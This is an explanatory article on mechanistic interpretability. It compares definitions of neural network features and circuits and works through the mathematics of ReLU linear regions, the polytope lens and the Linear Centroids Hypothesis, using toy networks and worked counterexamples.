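# Defining the features and circuits of neural networks: by input region, by activation direction, or by what they do

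## What "feature" and "circuit" are taken to mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Its central terms are "feature" and "circuit". A feature is, loosely, something the network has learned to detect, such as a curve in a photograph or the gender of a word. A circuit is a group of connected parts of the network that together perform some piece of its computation.

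Researchers agree on little beyond that loose sense. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small networks learn, criticizes the field's definitions in an appendix for generally lacking precise mathematical form. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal standards of evidence, lists four different objects that researchers call features: a single neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary and a node in a circuit. Two people can apply different definitions to the same network and find different features without either making an error.

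### The parts of a network

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The steps before the nonlinear function make up an affine map, and training adjusts its weights and constants. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one such sum together with its ReLU, and the neuron's activation is its output on a given input.

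A network with two inputs, two neurons and one output is enough to show the remaining terms:

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

n₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = n₁ − n₂

On the input (3, 1), the neurons have activations 4 and 2, and the output is 2. The pair (4, 2) is a point in the layer's activation space, the space of vectors the layer can output, which has one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. Reading an activation vector along a direction means multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. Reading (4, 2) along (1, 0), the direction of the first neuron, gives 4, and reading it along (1, 1) gives 6.

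The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives how fast each output changes with each input near a given point. Near (3, 1) both sums are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, the output simplifies to y = 2x₂, and the Jacobian is (0, 2). Near (1, 3) the second sum is negative, so the second neuron is off, y = x₁ + x₂, and the Jacobian is (1, 1). Inputs that switch on the same neurons share one affine formula, and a set of inputs to which the network applies a single affine map is called a linear region. A linear region is one kind of input region, which is a set of inputs that the network treats alike in some stated respect. The respect must be stated because different ones give different sets. For example, (3, 1) and (0, 2) lie in different linear regions, but grouping inputs by output would put them together, since both produce 2.

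Researchers draw a network's computation as a computational graph, with a node for each intermediate quantity and arrows to the quantities computed directly from it. They find out what a node contributes by intervening, which means changing its value on some input and recomputing everything downstream. Ablation deletes the value, often by setting it to zero. Patching replaces it with the node's value on another input. Steering adds something to it. On the input (3, 1), ablating n₂ raises the output from 2 to 4. Patching n₁ with its value from (1, 3) changes nothing, because that value is also 4. Steering along (1, 1) by any amount also leaves the output unchanged, because both neurons rise equally and the output is their difference.

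In real networks, single neurons rarely have such a tidy role. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the programme of studying circuits, describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and developed the sparse autoencoder to deal with them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each learned unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the input and is zero most of the time.

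### Rival definitions of a feature

The widest definition is in the glossary of *Zoom In*, where a feature is "a scalar function of the input", meaning any rule that assigns one number to each input. This definition covers how whiskery a picture looks, but also the number of its pixels whose brightness is a prime number. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found it too loose because it counts "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" as features just as it does "cat" and "car", although the first two look to them like mixtures of features. They also considered counting only properties that people can understand, but objected that a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might depend on some chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised, and that it would be odd to deny that this was a feature.

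Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Their example is the curve detector, a neuron that fires for curved edges at a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues had found such neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. The definition is attractive because it lets "car" be a feature of a small network that has no car neuron, if a larger network would have one. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular and warn against committing to any definition too early. Another difficulty is that the definition makes the features of the network being studied depend on another network, which nobody may ever train.

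Day-to-day work mostly uses a more concrete definition. Olah and colleagues claim that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. Elhage and colleagues write this as a formula. If features are present on some input with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and each has its own direction W₁, W₂ and so on, then the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The claim that networks encode features in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives approximately the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. A feature can still be a complicated function of the input,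 because the hypothesis only requires the step from the features to the activation vector to be linear.

A direction does not have to line up with any neuron. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions must overlap.

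The direction view is still the standard one. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. Because the concepts must be interpretable, this definition depends on human judgment, which Elhage and colleagues had tried to avoid. Joshi and colleagues avoid it by defining a feature as a subspace of the network's representation (a line, a plane or something larger) and treating whether it means anything as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

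A more ambitious definition treats the network as a compiled program and its features as the variables in the algorithm it implements. Joshi and colleagues, discussing a supposed "deception feature" in a language model, call this standard ontological faithfulness. They contrast it with instrumental adequacy, which requires only that interventions on the feature produce the expected effects. But a network may not implement any single clean algorithm, and even when it does, people may disagree about what it is. Researchers have explained the middle layer of one small network, trained only to add numbers on a clock face, in at least two ways: as multiplying by subtracting one approximate square from another, and as approximating a trigonometric integral.

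*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature partly by its effect on the network's output. A characteristic of the inputs, such as the whiskers in a picture of a cat, is a feature of the network only if it meets two requirements. The network must form a common representation for the inputs that share the characteristic, and that representation must influence what the network does downstream. If a classifier registers whiskers and they help to produce the answer "cat", whiskers are a feature. If it registers them but would give the same answer without them, the paper calls them a "spurious feature". "Unused property" is a safer name, since elsewhere in machine learning a spurious feature is usually one that the network uses but should not. The paper's hypothesis is that features are directions among vectors computed from the Jacobian rather than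 among activations, which builds the second requirement into the search for features.

Walker and colleagues' definition is functional, meaning that it counts something as a feature only if it affects what the network does. They compare it with the "concept" of Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), a variable that the context causes and that in turn causes the output. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also define a feature functionally, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to its presence or expression. They caution that a direction that steers a language model towards refusing requests may be one of several structures that bear on refusal.

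Learning theorists have an exact definition of feature learning, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* points out. They represent each input by the list of derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight, and take the inner product of these lists for pairs of inputs to get the neural tangent kernel. The network learns features if this kernel changes during training. The paper concedes that the definition offers limited interpretability. A list with one entry per weight does not show which properties of the input, such as whiskers, the network has learned to detect.

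### The property and its representation

Part of the disagreement is only about words. Olah and colleagues call a feature a function of the input and, in the same glossary entry, identify features with directions, which are objects inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the two using a philosophical distinction between a representation's content, which is what it represents, and its vehicle, which is what does the representing. For example, "red" is a content, and a direction in the fourth layer could be its vehicle. A reply in the online forum thread *What is a circuit?* makes the same distinction in terms that labs now use, calling the property of the input the feature and its internal representation the latent.

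The thread's example is the paper title "Not all Language Model Features are Linear". The paper's claim is about how language models encode properties, but a reader who takes "features" to mean the properties themselves will think it is about which properties the models pick out. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose old skills while learning new ones, uses three separate terms: "feature" for a pattern in the input, "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it, and "feature activation" for a number measuring how strongly the pattern is present in a given input.

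"Latent" most often has the narrower sense of one unit of a sparse autoencoder, and the distinction between a latent and a feature matters most there. A latent is a candidate feature. The autoencoder's training guarantees that the latent's direction helps to rebuild activation vectors from a few parts, but researchers still have to find out whether the direction corresponds to any property of the input and whether the network uses it.

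### One network, three descriptions

Even once the vocabulary is clear, researchers still have to choose which properties to list. Suppose a network sorts pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and researchers study it on twenty pictures. At one layer it computes two numbers for each picture: r, which is close to +1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones, and c, which is close to +1 for cubes and −1 for eggs. The next layer uses these to produce an answer. For example, a neuron computing ReLU(r + c − 1) gives about 1 for red cubes and 0 for the other three types. Weaker clues, such as fur on the blue eggs or slight translucency in the blue cubes, shift each picture's activations slightly.

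The obvious description has two features, redness and cubeness. It matches the variables of the program, as far as there is a program, and it best predicts the effects of changes. Adding 2 along the colour direction should turn every blue object red, so one rule covers both eggs and cubes. The description also applies to an object that is halfway between red and blue.

It is equally accurate to say that the layer has four features, one for each type of object. The four types sit near the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). This description divides the inputs into four regions, and the inputs in each region lead to the same answer. Software testers similarly sort possible inputs into classes and try a few from each. If the network's internal values differ clearly between the four groups and only slightly within them, someone checking the network for errors can examine four cases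 instead of every possible picture. The weakness of this description is that a purple cube fits none of the four types.

Finally, one can list twenty features, one per picture. The list reproduces the activations perfectly but is useless for a twenty-first picture. It is still the right description in some cases. If a system has so few possible inputs that someone can check them all, the full list is a proof of what it does. A language model has also probably memorised some facts, such as celebrities' birth dates, that follow no shorter rule.

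A sparse autoencoder might not learn the description that matches the program. Suppose it has four latents, whose directions have length 1 and whose strengths cannot be negative. It could learn red, blue, cube and egg, so that a red cube needs two latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. Or it could learn the four object types, so that a red cube needs one latent at strength √2, about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the four points exactly. Training commonly penalises total strength and would therefore favour the object types, although the network was built to compute with colour and shape. With twenty latents, the autoencoder could give each picture its own latent and recover the fur as well. The features it learns therefore depend on the dictionary size and the penalty as well as on the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the general point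 that the features sparse autoencoders find are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, and so leave its mechanism underdetermined.

Even when we know everything about a network, including the program it runs, which features it has can depend on the layer we look at. One layer later, after neurons like ReLU(r + c − 1), the four object types are variables in their own right.

### Circuits

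Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features, which can be neurons or directions. Its edges join features in adjacent layers and carry the weights between them in the original network. When the features are directions, the weight between two of them is the weight matrix between their layers multiplied by one direction on each side. Many of the circuits they study have fewer than a dozen features.

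The weights in such a circuit are fixed numbers that a person can inspect. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors largely from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. Each crude detector connects to a finished one through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The positive weights lie along a curve when the two detectors have similar orientations, and the weights are negative when the orientations are opposed. A larger circuit, for dog heads, spans four layers and has separate pathways for heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to either. Olah and colleagues stress that such claims can be refuted, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

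The definition of a circuit widened as researchers turned to language models. Almost all of these models are transformers, which alternate layers of ordinary neurons (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with attention heads, components that move information from one word of the text to another. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later components take as input. Barez and colleagues therefore let a node be either a feature or a whole component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, and an edge be any flow of information between nodes. One of their examples is a pair of attention heads that contribute together to in-context learning, in which a model uses patterns from earlier in its prompt.

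This applies more widely but loses some of the original precision. A whole attention head need not represent any one property of the input. Because components read from a running total, edges can connect layers that are not adjacent. An attention head also recalculates for each text how much every word draws on every other, so the strength of a connection may no longer be a single number in the trained weights.

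The criterion for calling a subgraph a circuit also changed. Much of the later work looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces some behaviour, which defines a circuit relative to a task. *What is a circuit?* compares this definition with another, in which circuits are sequences of operations on features. Under the second definition, changing what counts as a feature also changes the circuits. In the egg-and-cube network, for example, the neuron for red cubes combines colour and shape if the features are those two properties, but only passes one feature along if the features are the four types of object. Walker and colleagues link the terms even more closely by defining a circuit as the influence that a feature induces, so an unused property has no circuit.

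### Whether the output has to change

The definitions disagree about the two-neuron network given earlier. Near the input (3, 1), n₁ + n₂ equals 2x₁, so reading the activations along the direction (1, 1) recovers x₁ exactly. The output there is 2x₂, which does not depend on x₁. If a feature is a function of the input that has its own direction, x₁ is a feature here, but it is not one under Walker and colleagues' definition.

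Language models provide similar cases. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property off a network's activations. According to Joshi and colleagues, such probes recover parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the language model BERT with more than 97% accuracy, but in 2021, when Elazar and colleagues removed the information those probes relied on, BERT still predicted words almost as well. BERT encodes parts of speech in the sense that they can be extracted, but whether they count as its features depends on the definition.

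There is a good reason to require that a feature affect the output. A powerful enough classifier can find many properties in a network's activations, and a list of them does not explain what the network does. But whether a property affects the output can depend on which inputs are tested. In the small network, the second neuron is off at (1, 3), so the output is x₁ + x₂ and x₁ matters as much as x₂. A researcher who had tested only inputs near (3, 1) would have left x₁ off the list of features. A functional definition therefore gives a definite answer only once both the set of inputs and the output are specified. A definition by direction can give an answer before then, but it admits properties that may not affect the output. The choice between them depends on whether it is enough for a set of inputs to share a property inside the network, or whether that property must also change the output.

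## Mathematics of input regions

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions and applies the same affine map to every input within a region. This gives an exact definition of which inputs the network treats alike that does not depend on how researchers interpret its neurons or directions. Regions are therefore a natural starting point for defining features. A single region is far too small to be a feature, so each proposal depends on how it groups regions and whether the groups correspond to anything the network uses.

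### How a ReLU network divides its inputs

The network from the previous section, with n₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), n₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = n₁ − n₂, has four linear regions. The first neuron is on where x₁ + x₂ > 0, and the second where x₁ − x₂ > 0. The boundaries x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 are lines that cross at the origin and divide the plane into four wedges. The output is 2x₂ where both neurons are on, x₁ + x₂ where only n₁ is on, x₂ − x₁ where only n₂ is on, and 0 where both are off.

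With more than two inputs, the boundary of each first-layer neuron is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line. The neuron's weights and constant set the hyperplane's orientation and position, respectively. The boundaries of neurons in later layers bend. Suppose a second layer contains the neuron m = ReLU(y − 1), which is on where y exceeds 1. In the wedge where both earlier neurons are on, its boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = ½. In the wedge where only n₁ is on, it is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The two pieces meet at (½, ½), on the boundary of n₂. In the other two wedges y never reaches 1, so m does not divide them. Six of the eight possible on/off combinations of the three neurons occur in this network.

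The inputs that share one on/off pattern always form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) contains a proof. Once we fix the pattern, every neuron's sum is an affine function of the input, so requiring a neuron to be on, or to be off, is a linear inequality. A network with N hidden ReLU neurons gives N such inequalities, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form the polytope. Two neighbouring patterns can have the same affine map if the neuron that switches between them has no effect on the output, but researchers usually count regions by pattern.

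The number of possible activation patterns doubles with every ReLU neuron. Many never occur, but a network of ordinary size still has far more regions than any dataset has images. In *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) trained networks on several datasets and counted how many images fell into the same region. No region held more than one image at any point in training. Images shared a region only in drastically smaller networks, and then only when regions were defined by the boundaries of the early layers alone.

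A region that contains only one image cannot represent whiskers, which many images share. The list with one feature per picture of eggs and cubes has the same problem. The pattern also includes the state of every neuron, even those unrelated to whiskers, so it will differ between two photographs of the same cat.

### Neighbouring regions as one feature

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed grouping the regions. It started from a weakness in the view that features are directions. A direction keeps its meaning only within some range of strengths, and the view does not specify that range. If a network were entirely linear, multiplying one layer's activations by a positive constant would multiply the outputs by the same constant, and the most likely class would stay the same. With ReLUs, the class can change. In the network above,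 the activations (0.6, 0.2) give y = 0.4 and leave m off, while activations five times as large, (3, 1), point in the same direction but give y = 2 and turn m on. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, an image classifier eventually called it a cheetah.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" takes the activations of one layer as the input and uses the neurons of the following layers to divide it into polytopes. Each polytope has a "spline code", a string with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The paper proposes that a feature is "a group of nearby polytopes that implement similar transformations". The inputs in such a group form an input region, and the later layers transform them all in similar ways. The paper groups neighbours because two polytopes with a common boundary differ in the state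 of a single neuron, so their affine maps should be nearly the same unless that neuron has unusually large weights. The Hamming distance between two codes, which is the number of positions at which they differ, should therefore roughly track how differently the later layers transform inputs with those codes.

Black and colleagues checked whether such groups have a recognisable meaning. They clustered activations from the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small with a standard algorithm. Most clusters had a single meaning, such as one type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. Clustering the spline codes instead of the activations also worked, although the codes discard the size of every activation. One cluster in an early layer of GPT-2 contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different words for the patients in medical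 trials.

These results fit the proposal but do not favour it over directions, since activations that lie close together usually point the same way too. Black and colleagues also extracted 64 directions from the fourth layer of GPT-2 small with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that rebuilds data by adding up a few non-negative parts. If meaning belonged to polytopes, a single direction should have changed meaning from one group of polytopes to another. Most of the directions had one meaning throughout, which counts against the proposal. Black and colleagues took this to show that the maps applied in different polytopes are similar enough for some directions to be meaningful across all of them.

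A more basic objection is that a network with random weights also has linear regions, formed in the same way, so their existence is no evidence about what a network has learned. Regions can be informative only if training moves the boundaries to places that matter, and there is limited evidence that it does. For pairs of images, Black and colleagues divided the Hamming distance between the codes by the ordinary distance between the activations, to measure how densely boundaries lie between the two. In a trained InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and in an untrained copy they were not. The difference was far too consistent to be chance, and it was larger in layers nearer the output, but it was small enough that they started the vertical axis of their chart at 80% to make it visible. Balestriero and colleagues measured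 how far images lie from the nearest boundary and found that training changed these distances only slightly.

Black and colleagues also expected boundaries to explain the scaling problem, with a classifier's answer changing where a growing activation vector crosses many of them. Instead, they found that boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and zero. This dense shell appeared in trained networks, even along random directions, but not in untrained ones. As the vector grew beyond its original length, the answer often changed where boundaries were sparse. Boundaries therefore mark, at best, the lowest strength at which a direction keeps its meaning, not the highest.

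Transformers may avoid much of the problem because they rescale the residual stream each time a component reads from it. Rescaling preserves a vector's direction but may move it into a different polytope, and the amount of rescaling depends on everything else the model is representing. This should push a transformer towards using directions to carry meaning. The two descriptions also agree if every boundary passes through the origin, as with the four wedges above, because stretching a vector then never moves it out of its region.

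The most serious gap in the proposal, which Black and colleagues concede, is that they had no way to break a region down into features that a person can understand one at a time. Each input lies in exactly one polytope. In the egg-and-cube network, a group of neighbouring polytopes would contain the red cubes, but nothing about the group would separate the feature "red" from the feature "cube".

### From regions to centroids

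The Linear Centroids Hypothesis of Walker and colleagues attaches a vector to each region, using a geometric result by Balestriero and colleagues. Vectors can be added and split into parts, so the tools that researchers built for directions can also be used on regions.

A Voronoi diagram divides a space by choosing some points, called centroids, and assigning every location to the nearest one. A power diagram adds a number τ for each centroid μ, which enlarges or shrinks that centroid's cell. A location x belongs to the cell for which ‖x − μ‖² − τ is smallest, where ‖x − μ‖ is the distance from x to the centroid. Balestriero and colleagues, who call τ the radius, proved that every ReLU layer divides its inputs into a power diagram.

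The proof for one layer takes a few steps. A ReLU neuron outputs the larger of 0 and its weighted sum w·x + b. The on/off pattern that occurs at x is therefore the pattern that makes the total output of the layer as large as possible. For any pattern, let μ be the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on, and β the sum of their constants, so that the total under that pattern is μ·x + β. Now expand the power-diagram formula:

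‖x − μ‖² − τ = ‖x‖² − 2μ·x + ‖μ‖² − τ

If we choose τ = ‖μ‖² + 2β, the right-hand side becomes ‖x‖² − 2(μ·x + β). Since ‖x‖² is the same for every pattern, the pattern with the smallest value has the largest total μ·x + β. This is the pattern that occurs.

In the network with two neurons, the weight vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden layer's centroids are (2, 0) when both neurons are on, (1, 1) when only n₁ is, (1, −1) when only n₂ is, and (0, 0) when both are off. The constants are zero, so the radii are 4, 2, 2 and 0. For the input (3, 1), the formula gives −2, 2, 6 and 10 in the same order. The smallest value belongs to the centroid (2, 0), which is correct because both neurons are on at (3, 1).

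A centroid can lie away from the middle of its region. Here (1, 1) is on the edge of its wedge, and Balestriero and colleagues found that extra layers in a trained image classifier push the centroid further from the region that contains the image. The difference between neighboring centroids gives the orientation of the boundary between their regions. When the input crosses a boundary and one neuron switches on, the layer's centroid changes by exactly that neuron's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary. All of a layer's centroids are sums of the same few weight vectors, so adjusting one neuron moves many centroids at once, and a layer with K neurons can locate an input among up to 2ᴷ cells by evaluating only K sums.

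In a deeper network, the second layer divides each cell of the first into a power diagram of its own, the third layer divides those cells again, and so on. To express a later layer's centroid in terms of the original input, one multiplies it by the transposed matrix of the affine map that carried the input there. Worked through all the layers, this gives a short formula:

μ(x) = J(x)ᵀ**1**

Here J(x) is the Jacobian at x, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and **1** is a vector of ones. The centroid is therefore the sum of the rows of the Jacobian. Each row is the gradient of one output, so the centroid is also the gradient of the sum of all the outputs. For the full network, whose single output is y, the centroid is (0, 2) near (3, 1) and (1, 1) near (1, 3). The hidden layer's centroid near (3, 1) is (2, 0), which differs from the full network's because a centroid always describes a particular component.

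A single backward pass through the component, the operation used in training, computes the centroid without a search for region boundaries. This also works for networks without exact linear regions, such as transformers with smooth nonlinear functions, because they still have a Jacobian. Walker and colleagues treat such networks as approximately piecewise affine. In their April 2026 timings, collecting centroids took about 12% longer than collecting activations for the vision model DINOv2, but five times as long for the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

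Walker and colleagues describe the affine map in each region as a local "expert" and the centroid as a summary of what that expert does. They hypothesize that inputs which share a feature of the network have centroids that line up along a direction. One can then use a sparse autoencoder to look for features among centroids, exactly as among activations.

A researcher can learn from the centroids that an input matters, but not the threshold at which the network starts to respond to it. For example, the neurons ReLU(x₁ − 5) and ReLU(x₁ + 5) have the same centroids, (1, 0) when on and (0, 0) when off, although the first switches on at x₁ = 5 and the second at x₁ = −5. Their radii differ, at −9 and 11 for the regions where the neurons are on. Walker and colleagues leave the radii to future work.

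### What the two versions prove

Walker and colleagues published the theory in April 2026, and its main mathematical result changed direction in the May revision.

In April, they defined a feature of a layer as a collection of linear regions whose boundaries are nearly parallel. In support, they cited earlier findings that boundaries settle near a classifier's decision boundary during training. The definition requires any two normals (vectors perpendicular to the boundaries) to have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, where cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The proof of the theorem moves through a chain of neighbouring regions. Each step changes the centroid by a normal of the boundary crossed, and because the normals are nearly parallel, the centroids stay close to one straight line. Each step can stray sideways by at most about √(2ε)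 of its length, which is 14% when ε is 0.01.

The theorem is weaker for a feature of a deeper layer. The centroids form a line at that layer, but the inputs may have reached it through different affine maps, and each map sends the line to a different place in the original input space. The centroids there form one approximate line for each region of the earlier layers. The counts by Balestriero and colleagues suggest that, in networks of ordinary size, nearly every image is alone in its region. If so, each line contains only one image's centroid, and the theorem doesn't constrain the centroids, because a line can be drawn through any single point.

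The April paper described features and aligned centroids as equivalent, but its appendix derived aligned centroids from parallel boundaries and not the reverse. The May version drops the theorem, states the hypothesis directly in terms of centroids, and proves that centroids on one line imply parallel boundaries at the input of a single layer. The difference between two neighbouring centroids is perpendicular to the boundary between their regions, so if all the centroids lie on one line, every boundary is perpendicular to that line and the boundaries are parallel.

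The May result is more useful to anyone who searches for features, because the search finds directions among centroids and the researcher then wants to know what those directions imply about the network. But the result does not extend safely to centroids that are only close to a line, and real data provide only such centroids. For example, a layer with the neurons ReLU(10x₁) and ReLU(0.1x₂) has the four centroids (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 0.1) and (10, 0.1). All of them lie within 0.1 of the horizontal axis, yet the two neurons' boundaries are perpendicular. A neuron with small weights barely moves the centroid, whatever its orientation.

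It also matters whether "direction" means a line anywhere in the space or a ray from the origin. Suppose a layer has the neurons ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − 1), and x₁ is above zero. As x₂ increases, the centroid goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) to (1, 2). These centroids lie on a line, and the boundaries between their regions are parallel, but the cosine similarity between the first and the last is only 0.45. The April paper described its theorem as showing that experts align "as measured by cosine similarity", and by that measure these centroids would be badly aligned. Principal component analysis would find the line, because it subtracts the average before looking for directions.

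The theorems in both versions describe what it means geometrically for centroids to be aligned. Neither version proves that pictures with whiskers will have aligned centroids in a network that uses whiskers. That is the hypothesis, and it has to be tested by experiment.

### Separating two sets of inputs

Walker and colleagues include a lemma meant to connect regions to the difference between extracting a property and using it. Suppose two sets of inputs differ in some characteristic, and a ReLU network has consistently different on/off patterns for them. According to the lemma, a hyperplane must then separate the activations of the two sets at some layer. Walker and colleagues treat this separation as the extraction of the characteristic, and hold that the network uses the characteristic only once neurons have placed their own boundaries between the two sets. A linear probe looks for such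 a hyperplane, so on this account a successful probe establishes a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

The necessary part is false as stated. A counterexample is a network whose only hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), followed by a linear output. One set contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Inputs in the first set switch on both neurons or neither, and those in the second switch on exactly one, so the sets have no pattern in common. The activations are (1, 1) and (0, 0) for the first set, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the second. Both pairs have the midpoint (½, ½), which would have to lie on both sides of any hyperplane that separated them. The activations are therefore not linearly separable, and a linear output cannot change that. The inputs are not linearly separable either, since both pairs have the midpoint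 (0, 0).

The proof fails where Walker and colleagues infer from the difference in patterns that some neuron is on only for inputs in one of the two sets. In the example, each neuron is on for one member of each set. The lemma becomes true if we add the premise that some neuron is on for every input in one set and off for every input in the other. That neuron's boundary is then a separating hyperplane in the space of activations that feed into it. It would not be enough for a neuron to be on only for inputs in one set. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is on for (1, 1) and off for the other three inputs, but its boundary leaves (−1, −1) on the same side as the second set.

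The lemma also holds if all the inputs in each set share one pattern. Two different patterns must differ at some neuron, so that neuron is on throughout one set and off throughout the other. But this premise confines each set to a single region, and a network of ordinary size would rarely place two images in the same region. Real sets of inputs might instead satisfy the weaker premise about one neuron.

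The claim that separation is not sufficient is correct, as the same two neurons show. If one cluster of inputs lies near (1, 1) and another near (3, 3), the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 separates them, so a probe could tell them apart. But both neurons are on for every input in both clusters, so the activation patterns are identical.

The lemma's account of use is harder to defend, because a network can have a boundary between two sets without using the difference between them. If the output is h₁ alone, h₂ still has a boundary between positive and negative x₂, even though x₂ never affects the output. A network can also use a difference without a boundary. The same network outputs 1 for (1, 1) and 3 for (3, 3), and no neuron switches between them. Whether centroids can separate used properties from unused ones therefore depends on the row sum, not the lemma.

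### Four networks with known answers

The table covers three networks built on h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and one purely linear network. In all four, x₁ is positive and the status of the property x₂ is in question.

| Outputs | Centroid when x₂ > 0 | Centroid when x₂ < 0 | Does x₂ affect the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | No |
| h₁ + h₂ and −h₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes |
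| h₂ and h₂, then softmax | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | No |
| 3x₁ + x₂ | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | Yes |

When the output is h₁, the theory works as intended. A researcher can read x₂ from the activations whenever it is positive, because h₂ then equals x₂, but neither the output nor the network's centroids depend on x₂. Excluding information that the output doesn't use is the clearest advantage of centroids over activations. Walker and colleagues' experiment with coloured clothing images tests the same effect in a trained network.

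The advantage depends on computing the centroid for the whole network, through to the output. For the hidden layer alone, whose outputs are h₁ and h₂, the centroid is (1, 1) when both inputs are positive and (1, 0) when only x₁ is, so it does depend on x₂. This is correct by Walker and colleagues' definition, since x₂ affects the layer's output. But in large models they mostly compute centroids for a single block, and a property that affects the block's output may have no effect on the network's output.

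The network with outputs h₁ + h₂ and −h₂ depends on x₂, but its centroids don't show this. The input (1, 1) gives the outputs 2 and −1, and the input (1, −1) gives 1 and 0. Both outputs change, but their sum is 1 each time. The centroid is the gradient of that sum, so h₂ cancels and the centroids are identical to those of the network that ignores x₂. Subtracting the second output from the first would give the gradient (1, 2) when x₂ is positive and reveal the dependence. But any fixed weighting of the outputs misses changes that cancel in the weighted sum. The full Jacobian avoids this problem, but it is a matrix for each input, and much of the appeal of a centroid is that it is a vector.

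Within a single ReLU layer, this kind of cancellation cannot hide a boundary. Each neuron's output is never negative and bends upwards where the neuron switches on, so the bends add up in the sum. The proof that a layer forms a power diagram relies on this when it uses the sum to determine the region. This justification for summing the outputs fails when the component ends in a linear map with negative weights.

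The network with two copies of h₂ has the opposite problem. Softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This network's two scores are always equal, so both probabilities are always one half and x₂ never changes the prediction. But the centroid of the scores changes from (0, 0) to (0, 2) when x₂ becomes positive.

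The example is contrived, but the problem is general. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a classifier's predictions do not depend on the average of its scores. The centroid of the scores is the gradient of their sum, which is the average multiplied by the number of classes, so it describes only the part of the scores that the softmax discards. Using the probabilities instead does not help. They always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and every input would have the centroid (0, 0).

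In a trained classifier, the neurons that shift the average score are largely the same ones that shift the differences between scores, so the centroid of the scores may still track what matters for the predictions. The mathematics does not guarantee this, so each case needs to be checked against the actual predictions. The problem does not arise for a network with a single output, such as the one Walker and colleagues trained to tell the inside of a star from the outside.

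A linear network has the same centroid for every input. If the output is 3x₁ + x₂, the centroid is (3, 1) everywhere. Its nonzero entries show that both x₁ and x₂ affect the output, but it doesn't show how much of either an input contains. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (100, 0) have the same centroid, although their outputs are 3 and 300. A sparse autoencoder trained on this network's centroids would receive the same vector every time. Under the April definition, which requires boundaries, the network would have no features.

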